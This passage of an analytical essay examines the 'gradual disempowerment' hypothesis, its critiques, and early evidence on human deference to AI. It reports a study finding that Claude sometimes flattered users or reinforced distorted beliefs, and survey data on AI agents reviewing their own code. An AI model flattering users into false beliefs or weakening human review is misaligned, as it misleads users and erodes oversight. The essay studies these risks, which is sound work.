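*Gradual disempowerment* is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Employers have to keep the workers they need willing to work, and governments that depend on those workers' taxes have a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If no employer needs them, people lose their pay and may also lose this leverage. The hypothesis involves neither a machine takeover nor the final shock in Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway.

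Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) first published the argument in January 2025 and presented a shorter version, *Position*, at a machine-learning conference that July. It has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought.
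3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. Therefore people could permanently lose influence over all of them and, in the extreme case, the means to stay alive.

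The five premises don't establish that the loss would be permanent. For that, people must also fail to reverse it once they notice.

Even the modest first premise can be disputed. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion surveys with 1,779 changes to US policy proposed between 1981 and 2002. They found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no effect on policy after accounting for the wishes of rich people and interest groups. Later researchers replied that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about nine in ten of these proposals, and that the rich won only slightly more often when the two groups disagreed.

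If Gilens and Page are right, their result weakens the first premise but gives some support to the second. Americans are richer and live longer than they did a century ago. If their votes counted for little, something else must have made the system serve them, possibly the fact that it depended on them.

### Why it matters to be needed

American workers receive roughly 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up nearly 70% of GDP, so firms need people both as workers and as customers.

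If AI can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for ten cents, the wage at which it pays to hire a person for that work might be below ten cents an hour. Economists rightly point out that there is always some wage at which hiring a person pays. But David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that employing people may be more trouble than their work is worth, just as firms wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

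As people earn less from work, their spending would have less influence on what firms make. More of the economy would produce what automated firms buy from one another, such as chips and power stations, and less would produce food and housing. Investors would also have less reason to fund universities, because a trained person would earn them less than a machine.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In 2024 individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of US federal revenue. Soldiers can also refuse orders. A coup in Moscow collapsed in August 1991 after elite troops refused to storm the parliament, but an automated army might carry out such an order. Duvenaud told the interviewer that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and he thinks this need is why Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries.

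Culture has also depended on people, because only they could invent customs and beliefs and pass them on. A culture that harmed its members badly enough therefore tended to die out with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected sex and violence and did not survive. If AI produces much of what people read and AI systems pass ideas to one another, a belief that ruins its human followers could still spread.

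*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the argument, objects that people would still choose what to watch and read. Those who chose badly would visibly suffer, and others would copy those who flourished. This correction does happen, but slowly and unreliably. Duvenaud gives the example of clickbait. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is poor, but producers who make something better lose their audience to those who don't.

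The fifth premise is that these losses reinforce one another. Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI and spends some of the extra profit on lobbying against a rule that requires human drivers. If the government drops the rule, rival companies automate too. The drivers' union loses its members and can no longer afford to lobby, while the government collects more of its revenue from automated companies and has more reason to please them. Children who grow up with AI tutors and companions may find this normal. Some people in the AI industry are already spending money on politics. In August 2025, investors and executives from the industry launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules.

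### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Relative disempowerment* means that people's share of influence falls, even if they live better than before. *Absolute disempowerment* means that they can no longer secure what they need.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 to workers. After automation it produces 500 and pays them 15%, or 75 units. If prices haven't changed, workers can buy a quarter more than before, although their share of income has dropped from 60% to 15%. Now suppose automated firms bid so much for land and energy that the cost of living doubles. The 75 units then buy only what 37.5 used to, so workers are poorer than when they earned 60, even though the economy is five times as large.

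Not everyone thinks relative disempowerment is bad. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* raises the possibility of a society of happy people whom benevolent AI systems manage expertly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and warns that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to more competent AI systems that share people's aims, just as adults don't let a ten-year-old make big decisions.

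But most ten-year-olds have parents who love them, and they grow up. Relative disempowerment can be dangerous even when it is pleasant, because people with little influence would depend indefinitely on AI systems continuing to serve them and would have few ways to object if that changed.

### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that gets its revenue from AI with *rentier states*, which get much of their income from natural resources. Oil supplies most of the Kuwaiti government's revenue, and citizens pay no income tax. In May 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years. Yet Kuwaitis have free health care and well-paid government jobs, so their position resembles relative disempowerment. Equatorial Guinea is closer to absolute disempowerment, because oil made it one of Africa's richest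 countries per person but most of its people remained poor.

It is harder to show that oil caused any of this. Equatorial Guinea's president seized power in 1979, well before the oil boom. The political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil income tend to be less democratic, but when Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades, they found no such effect. Ross and a co-author replied that the effect appeared only after governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s.

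Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. It put much of the oil revenue into a public fund worth about $2 trillion in 2025, more than $350,000 for each resident. The rich democracies adopting AI have more in common with Norway than with Equatorial Guinea. India held its first general election under universal suffrage in 1951–52, when very few Indians paid income tax, so a government's need for tax revenue can't be the only source of democracy.

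In some respects the oil comparison understates the danger. A ruler with oil money still needs soldiers who will obey, whereas AI could replace the soldiers. Oil states also sell to foreign economies that run on human work, and a fully automated world would have no such customers. Finally, a fall in oil prices can make a government turn back to its taxpayers, which a government funded by AI might never need to do. Saudi Arabia, for example, introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020, after oil revenue had dropped.

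The comparison exaggerates the danger in another respect. Rulers can own an oilfield outright, but private companies own most advanced AI. A president who lost income tax revenue would depend on those companies, which might limit presidential power without giving ordinary people any more power.

### Would owners and voters lose control?

People who earn no wages could still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems receive no wages, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn money, it argues, governments can tax it at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. On this view, automation would concentrate wealth among a few people without disempowering humanity as a whole.

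Duvenaud replies with historical examples, according to Rob Wiblin's summary of the interview. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

One weakness of the analogy is that the aristocrats lost ground to factory owners, who could hold property, while AI systems can't. For human owners to lose ground to AI, either the law would have to change or the owners would have to lose control of what AI managers do with their property. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one of the co-authors expected AI rights to be the most important question, and the existing safeguard in that area to start breaking down first. The critic doubted that owners would lose out merely because they understood little.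 Shareholders today know hardly anything about what their companies do and still receive the profits.

Ownership is a plausible defence for people who own a lot. The richest tenth of American households hold close to 90% of household-owned shares. Everyone else would need a public fund like Norway's or regular payments from the government, and would have to defend them politically.

Pensioners show that people can keep political influence after they stop working. Older Americans vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. But pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and the state still needs those workers. Duvenaud fears that if nearly everyone lived on government payments, citizens would have little to do but campaign for a larger share, making politics so unstable that governments would look for ways to shut them out. This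 scenario is speculative, and governments might find it easier to pay people than to fight them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains a guess that all humans being disempowered while AI does what its users intend is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. A LessWrong commenter puts the chance of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at 40%. Both numbers are intuitions, and they cover different outcomes.

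The objection about ownership therefore changes the conclusion more than it reduces the danger. If a few hundred owners keep control and eight billion people lose it, almost everyone is disempowered, even though humanity as a whole is not. A permanent oligarchy could still be an existential catastrophe, for the same reason that Ord counts a permanent dictatorship as one.

### Loyal AI and the pressure of competition

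An AI system truly loyal to its user could warn of these dangers and suggest what to do. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. He doubts it would be enough, partly because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to act together. Many Europeans saw the First World War coming, and their preparations for it helped cause it.

The layoff trap described earlier shows how good advice can fail. An honest AI adviser would have to tell each firm to automate, even though the firms lose when they all do so. AI might make it easier to check whether firms are keeping an agreement to limit automation, but it would not remove their incentive to break it.

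Users also want things that conflict. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that someone may want a good future but also want to avoid thinking about unpleasant subjects. An AI system that respects the second wish may serve its user faithfully while the user gradually gets into trouble. If it overrides that wish for the user's own good, the user is no longer fully in charge.

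Some people may also lack a loyal AI system. Governments have good reasons to stop AI from helping terrorists, but they may also stop it from helping to organise an effective protest. Duvenaud expects officials might keep the obedient versions and leave everyone else with restricted ones. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares people to monkeys in a forest near a city where humans make all the decisions. Only some of the monkeys have human advocates there. The advocates may be sincere, but others in the city care only about its growth.

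The third and fourth premises depend partly on how much of a competitive disadvantage human oversight would be. Duvenaud imagines that once machines operate better than surgeons, letting a person operate will look as irresponsible as handing the scalpel to a visiting child. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, that governments can regulate companies, and that rivals who deal with one another repeatedly can learn to cooperate.

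The outcome depends on how much human oversight slows economic growth. If two countries start with economies of the same size, and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8% because it keeps people in charge, the first economy will be 2.5 times as large as the second after 50 years. The slower country might well survive. If the rates are 20% and 10%, the first economy will be nearly 80 times as large, and the slower country would find it hard to defend itself.

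Rules that bind all competitors can remove part of this pressure. Airlines still put two pilots on a large passenger jet, although the autopilot does much of the flying. No airline loses business by doing this, because regulators require the same of its rivals. But those pilots still make flights safer. The rule would be much harder to defend if human intervention regularly caused crashes, so the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves.

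### Conflict, resistance and the data-centre votes

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios watch their influence disappear and hardly fight back.

We can illustrate the difference with invented numbers. Suppose people lose 10 units of influence, and each unit lost leads to the loss of another half unit. The losses of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20. Now suppose each unit lost also provokes enough resistance to win back 0.3 units. The net further loss per unit is then 0.2, and the total is 12.5. If resistance instead wins back 0.7 units for each unit lost, the total is about 8.3, which is less than the initial loss.

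The resistance to AI that Jedlička expects has precedents. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days, and Hollywood studios agreed not to require writers to use AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than earlier machine-breakers did. Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it or because they have become attached to it, and imagines "AI-loyalists" in conflict with "anti-AI radicals".

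Countries may also diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government controls deployment more tightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that they would all slide into the same permanent disempowerment. Fear of powerful AI might change politics enough to redirect the technology before it arrives, a possibility Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

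This is a good objection to the claim that human influence would decline smoothly, but a weaker one to the claim that it would eventually be lost, because resistance can fail. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. The Swing rioters had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička accepts that suppressed revolts can strengthen those in power and that a long gradual decline remains possible.

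The Hollywood writers could strike effectively because the studios needed scripts. If AI could write equally good scripts, a studio could wait out a strike indefinitely. According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues similarly assume that automated security forces could contain a revolution. Much of the resistance Jedlička expects therefore depends on people still being needed, so it would be strongest before AI had replaced most of their work.

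Local votes in the United States on 3 November 2026 were a small test of this argument. CNBC counted 41 ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

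The results are evidence for Jedlička's claim that the growth of AI provokes organised opposition, and that ordinary people can still win against rich companies. They don't measure national opinion, because campaigners tend to put data centres on the ballot where opposition is already strong. Opponents mainly objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so people who voted against a data centre may still ask chatbots for advice.

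Local votes against data centres probably do little to limit AI adoption. A company can build in another town, and offices in the town that voted no can still use AI that runs elsewhere. Even a national limit on computing capacity would restrain use less over time if models became more efficient. If the computing needed for a typical task halved every year, the same data centres could handle eight times as many tasks after three years.

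A wide enough revolt could still make computing scarce and expensive. That would slow adoption for a while, but it would also slow the training of more capable models. To limit reliance on AI directly, opponents would need rules about its use, like those the Hollywood writers won. Such rules are harder to enforce than a ban on building a data center.

### Could people take their influence back?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish delegation from permanent disempowerment and argue that the step from one to the other needs its own evidence. A city council that lets AI plan its bus routes has delegated a decision, but it can take the decision back as long as it has the legal right to do so and could replace the system. Loss of control becomes permanent only when no realistic way to restore it remains.

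*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow process gives people time to learn what is happening and to respond with the help of powerful AI. If everyone were losing control, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it. This seems right for losses that people notice, but they may miss some. The harm from leaded petrol built up for decades while people mistook its effects for normal.

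A gradual loss of influence might not be slow. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz understands "gradual" as a contrast with a sudden takeover, and thinks the whole process might take only a few years. That would leave people little time to learn from experience.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) gives a reason control might be hard to recover. Governments that keep responding to visible crises move their experts away from long-term work. As AI takes over more decisions, the remaining staff get less practice, until officials can no longer judge the AI's advice. Rebuilding their expertise would then cost more than any government wanted to spend. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways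 to challenge AI decisions.

Those dates come from a stylised model of a world in which AI far more capable than today's already allocates resources, so they are not forecasts. The simulation shows that the assumptions can produce a trap, but not that real governments would fall into it. Governments have also rebuilt lost skills when they had to, as many did with public health after COVID-19 began, though usually late and at great expense.

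Kulveit suspects that people dismiss the problem too easily because they expect somebody else to solve it. A commenter on his follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, calls this a fallacy. An economist may assume that the state will redistribute income, while a political scientist may assume that a prosperous economy will keep citizens powerful. Both could be wrong if the state and the economy stop needing people at the same time.

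Critics in the same discussion reasonably ask for a detailed story in which each step is plausible. Kulveit and colleagues explain many ways influence could weaken, but they don't show concretely how the last few people in charge would lose it.

### Which steps need more capable AI

Kulveit and colleagues write that "even incremental improvements in AI capabilities" can undermine human influence. Their argument therefore depends on models continuing to improve, but not on a sudden leap in frontier capability.

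Some of the premises don't depend on better models. Societies already serve people partly because they need those people, and money buys political influence. Existing software also harms people by maximizing rewards such as the attention that clickbait attracts. Wider use could make this harm worse even if the software never improved, though more capable AI would probably find more ways to exploit people's weaknesses.

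AI could replace human work and thought through wider adoption alone, but only up to a point. If frontier capability stopped advancing today, firms could go on replacing clerks and programmers for years. If they eventually automated a third of all paid work, while total output and the remaining workers' wages stayed the same, labour's share of income would fall from 60% to 40%. Workers would have less influence, but hospitals, building sites and armies would still need them, and governments would still depend largely on their taxes.

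Kulveit and colleagues' full conclusion, that humans could lose influence over nearly everything, requires "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions", from companionship to government. Today's models can prove famous theorems, but people still do most of the world's work. By the paper's account, wider adoption of existing AI could cause some relative disempowerment, but the full loss of influence would require more capable AI.

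## Evidence on how far people already defer to AI

If existing AI can already weaken human influence to some degree, early signs might appear in how people use it. People who merely delegate a task to AI can easily take it back, whereas the tax office in the earlier example depended on AI because it had let its trained staff go. Researchers can measure delegation by counting the tasks people hand over, but to measure dependence they need to see how well people do those tasks without AI.

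### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write the original argument about gradual disempowerment.

They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, against their own convictions. Or the person might submit a public comment, drafted by the chatbot,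 that misstates their position.

Deference doesn't count as disempowerment by itself, because a patient may be right to trust a doctor. Losing a skill doesn't always count either, since someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off by this definition. Even a prisoner can be situationally empowered, so the concept is much narrower than power in the ordinary sense.

Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured each conversation's *potential* to lead to one of these outcomes. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation would be rated severe if the AI confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus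 4.5's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient for a four-level scale, because it counts a "severe" rating as agreement when a person chose "moderate".

The table shows the main rates and what they would mean for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, an illustrative figure from Sharma and colleagues.

| | Share of conversations | Conversations per day |
|---|---|---|
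| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer than severe potential to distort beliefs, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any topic, and in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

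Some users had Claude script their romantic messages, including how many hours to wait before sending them. Several regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and ended relationships because of them, and most of these users expressed no regret.

Even a low rate produces many cases when use is this heavy, but the number of people affected is harder to estimate. Someone who has three conversations a day has about 1,100 a year. If severe distortion of beliefs occurred at random across conversations, that person would have a better than even chance of experiencing it at least once a year. But the cases probably cluster among a smaller number of troubled or heavy users. The study examined each conversation in isolation, so it can't show whether they do.

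Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to classification errors. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two thirds of the reported figure for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as precise, but they think actual harm is probably undercounted, since someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

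Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. Most often it flattered users by agreeing with what they already believed, which pushes different people in different directions. Such flattery is therefore less likely to shift overall public opinion than nudging everyone towards the same candidate.

### Rising rates and favourable ratings

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Users were discussing high-risk subjects more often, but this doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

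The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer users complain about plain mistakes, so troubling conversations could make up more of the rated sample without becoming more common overall.

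Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential, and to those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average only where people had acted or judged against their own values, which is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs used to identify such cases.

Companies that train models on user ratings might therefore teach them to encourage deference. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. The scores therefore did little to discourage such answers, though they didn't favor them as users' ratings appear to.

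The study mainly measures delegation and how it might turn out. Its nearest measure of dependence is a separate rating for users who struggle to function without AI. That rating was moderate or severe in 3,850 conversations. Some of these users worried about reaching their message limit, and one group asked questions such as "should I shower or eat first". But nobody observed how these users coped without the chatbot.

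### Colonoscopies after the AI is switched off

Medicine has better evidence on dependence, because researchers have studied doctors working without AI after getting used to it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill by using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

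The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to catch what they missed. But the study wasn't randomized, so the season or a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. It ended after three months, too soon to show whether the doctors would have regained their skill with practice.

A later study found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

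| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but after the AI was removed, the doctors' results, adjusted for differences between patients, were no better or worse than at the start. The trial therefore provided no evidence that AI teaches doctors or makes them worse.

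The Norwegian trial weakens the Polish finding without refuting it. Its margin of error is consistent with a fall of about five points among experienced doctors. It also counted only larger polyps, so its result would not show whether doctors had become worse at spotting small ones. And the AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may have had little reason to rely on it.

Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who had learned with AI scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. But they studied only six doctors, far too few to establish whether it helps.

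These studies measure only mild dependence. Every doctor could still perform a colonoscopy without AI, and the dispute is over a few percentage points. The Polish and Norwegian doctors had also used AI for months rather than decades. The models of skill loss among fund managers and officials assume much longer exposure, which nobody has yet been able to study.

### How much people still do in AI-assisted work

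Software companies keep the most detailed records of what people and AI each contribute. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that AI was automating some parts of AI research at Google DeepMind "but humans remain involved", and that it had not significantly sped up the research overall. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

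The remaining changes, about 12%, needed neither. Steering can mean anything from a one-line request to a complete redesign, so the 88% indicates how often people took part, not how much they decided.

Measuring how much of the code AI writes gives a very different impression. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that the AI-generated share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing the result. Both figures can be right, because AI can write most of the lines in a change that a person requested and checked.

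In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This seems to conflict with October's finding about speed, but the article describes people as still involved, with AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems.

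Data from GitHub cover far more programmers. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents drafted 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to code) in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) adds that the 110 million pull requests agents drafted in September were about six times their March total. On these rounded figures, the pull requests that agents *didn't* draft also increased, from about 90 million to roughly 160 million, so people apparently did more work even though their share of it fell.

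Human review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers don't understand what they approve. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. Even so, the 47% figure is a concern because AI models often share blind spots.

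These figures all measure delegation. They don't show how much slower Google's engineers would be, or what they could no longer do, if Google told them to write all their code by hand. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, offers one hint. Claude writes roughly 90% of the team's code, and nobody keeps a complete mental model of it, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). If Claude became unavailable, the engineers would have to study the code before they could safely change much of it. But few people fully understand a large program written by humans either, so only a trial without AI could show how much harder the job had become.

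### What would show a society losing influence

This evidence falls well short of showing that any society is losing influence over its economy, culture or government. The conversations came from one company's chatbot, the two main colonoscopy studies covered only 32 doctors in total, and programming is among the jobs where AI is most useful. More importantly, the six-step argument about gradual disempowerment depends on whether institutions still need people and respond to them, which none of these studies measured. Many people could ask chatbots for dating advice while their government still did what voters want. People could also lose influence without using AI themselves, if employers no longer needed their work and governments no longer needed their taxes.

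Sharma and colleagues suggest one way that personal deference might affect a whole society. Before AI competes with people directly, they expect teams of people and AI to outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams mostly pass on the AI's judgments, more and more important work would reflect values that none of those people hold. They can't test this with their data, but researchers could ask people who use AI to draft reports, laws or public comments whether the final text matches their own views.

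Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that tests of what models can do may not reflect how much work AI has taken over, or whether people can still oversee it. They propose better indicators for AI research, including the share of spending that goes on capital. The equivalents for a whole country would be labour's share of national income and the share of government revenue that comes from taxing people's work, both of which governments already publish. If these shares fell steadily in industries or regions that adopted AI early, but not elsewhere, that would suggest AI was making people less necessary.

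Other tests could measure whether people in charge of AI systems control them. An official who approves 99% of an AI system's recommendations may be checking carefully or not at all. An auditor could find out which by slipping 100 known errors into the official's queue and counting how many the official approves. To measure dependence, a benefits office could switch off its AI for one day every few months and record how many claims the staff decide correctly. If that number kept falling over several years, the office would be losing the ability to do this work without AI.

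The most direct evidence would come from comparing the policies people want with the policies they get, as Gilens and Page did for the United States. Researchers could repeat the comparison every few years in states that hand many government decisions to AI and in similar states that don't. Voters would be losing influence if policy matched their wishes less and less closely in the states that rely heavily on AI but not in the others.

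## Whether adoption-driven risk can be separated from capability-driven risk

Gradual disempowerment could begin with today's models but would probably need better ones to run its full course, so it doesn't fit neatly under either adoption or capability. A defender of the simple split might say that capability was therefore the real cause all along. To judge that reply, we can write the split as an argument:

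1. A catastrophe requires capabilities that only the most advanced models have.
2. Wide use of ordinary models does limited harm, and society can recover from it.
3. Adoption is slow enough for people to notice problems and correct them in time.
4. Therefore, anyone worried about catastrophe need only watch the frontier.

If catastrophe requires the most advanced models, the conclusion follows without the other two premises. Those premises are a fallback for someone who accepts that ordinary models could do serious damage but expects that the damage will stay small or that people will stop it.

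### Which cases challenge which premise

Herding, in which many traders or programs make the same move at once, is the clearest reason to doubt that catastrophe requires frontier capabilities. The stock market crashes of 1987 and 2010 show that simple trading programs can help set off a selling spiral, though not that the spiral can do catastrophic damage.

The same premise is also vague about time. Toner points out that abilities quickly get cheaper, so even if every catastrophe needs an ability that first appears at the frontier, the model that causes one may be quite ordinary by the time it happens.

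Displacement and gradual disempowerment cast doubt on the premise that society can recover. People who retire early rather than wait in a long queue for retraining mostly don't return to work, and a public that has lost its influence may lack the means to regain it. Correlated failures have so far supported the premise, since most services returned within hours or days. That would change if users had let their trained staff go, as the tax office did.

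Job displacement is also the most direct challenge to the premise about time, because faster adoption makes the same job losses more harmful. Correlated failure raises a different problem, because people can't correct a fault before it appears, just as farmers learned little about their crop's weakness in the good years before the corn blight.

### Sorting the four cases

The table applies the two tests to each case. It also covers whether the risk could become catastrophic, because a risk can grow with adoption without ever doing so.

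| | Does wider adoption raise the risk if the frontier stops? | Do better models raise the risk if use stays the same? | Could adoption alone make it catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated failure | Yes. One flaw reaches everyone who relies on the model | Unclear. Better models fail less often, but their remaining errors are more alike | Possibly, if essential services share a model and can't work without it |
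| Herding | Yes. More money reacts to the same news or follows the same selling rules | Probably not much. Even simple programs can herd | Possibly, if a crash spreads to banks and lending |
| Displacement | Yes, up to a limit. Firms have not automated all the work that existing models can do | Somewhat. A better model needs fewer people to check its work | Uncertain. It depends on how much work existing models can take over, and how fast |
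| Gradual disempowerment | Partly. Income and tax revenue come to depend less on people's work | Yes. A more capable system can exploit people's weaknesses better | Probably not. Hospitals, building sites and armies would still need people |

These entries are judgments, and a reasonable person could change several of them. Herding comes closest to needing only adoption. The selling rules that caused most of the damage in Kohli's simulation need no intelligence, and many investors already use AI for investment decisions, though some may hand over their savings only once a system is good enough to trust.

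The entry for displacement probably understates the role of capability, because better models displace people mainly by taking on new tasks, which the test counts as adoption. Gradual disempowerment requires both adoption and better models to run its full course.

### Capability as a limit and a cause

Someone who defends the distinction between adoption-driven and capability-driven risk can accept that harm comes through adoption and still consider capability more important. Capability limits what adoption can do, since a firm can't replace its translators with software until the software can translate. Capability also drives adoption, because firms buy AI when it becomes good enough to be worth the trouble.

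Levy Yeyati's model of displacement helps show how much the limit matters. In that model, AI currently does īa of all work, where ī is its eventual share and a is the fraction of that share that firms have automated. The model holds ī fixed, but more capable AI would presumably raise it. Suppose ī is 20% and a is 30%, so AI does 6% of all work. If firms adopt fully and AI doesn't improve, AI's share of all work rises to 20%. If AI improves until ī is 50% and a stays the same, the share rises to 15%. If both happen, it rises to 50%.

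Of that 44-point increase, adoption alone accounts for 14 points and capability alone for 9. The other 21 points appear only when both rise, so we can't assign them to either. Stopping frontier development would prevent most of the increase, as the defender says, but adoption of existing models would still raise the share of work done by AI from 6% to 20%.

Some evidence supports the claim that capability drives adoption. Borri and colleagues found that companies more exposed to AI agents cut back on job advertisements after Anthropic released a better coding agent. But product design and technical support can also raise adoption a great deal while frontier capability barely changes. Few people used ChatGPT's "thinking" models until OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that switched to them automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that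 use then rose dramatically, and they describe GPT-5 as an advance in usability more than in capability. OpenAI also sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work.

### How fast the limit is rising

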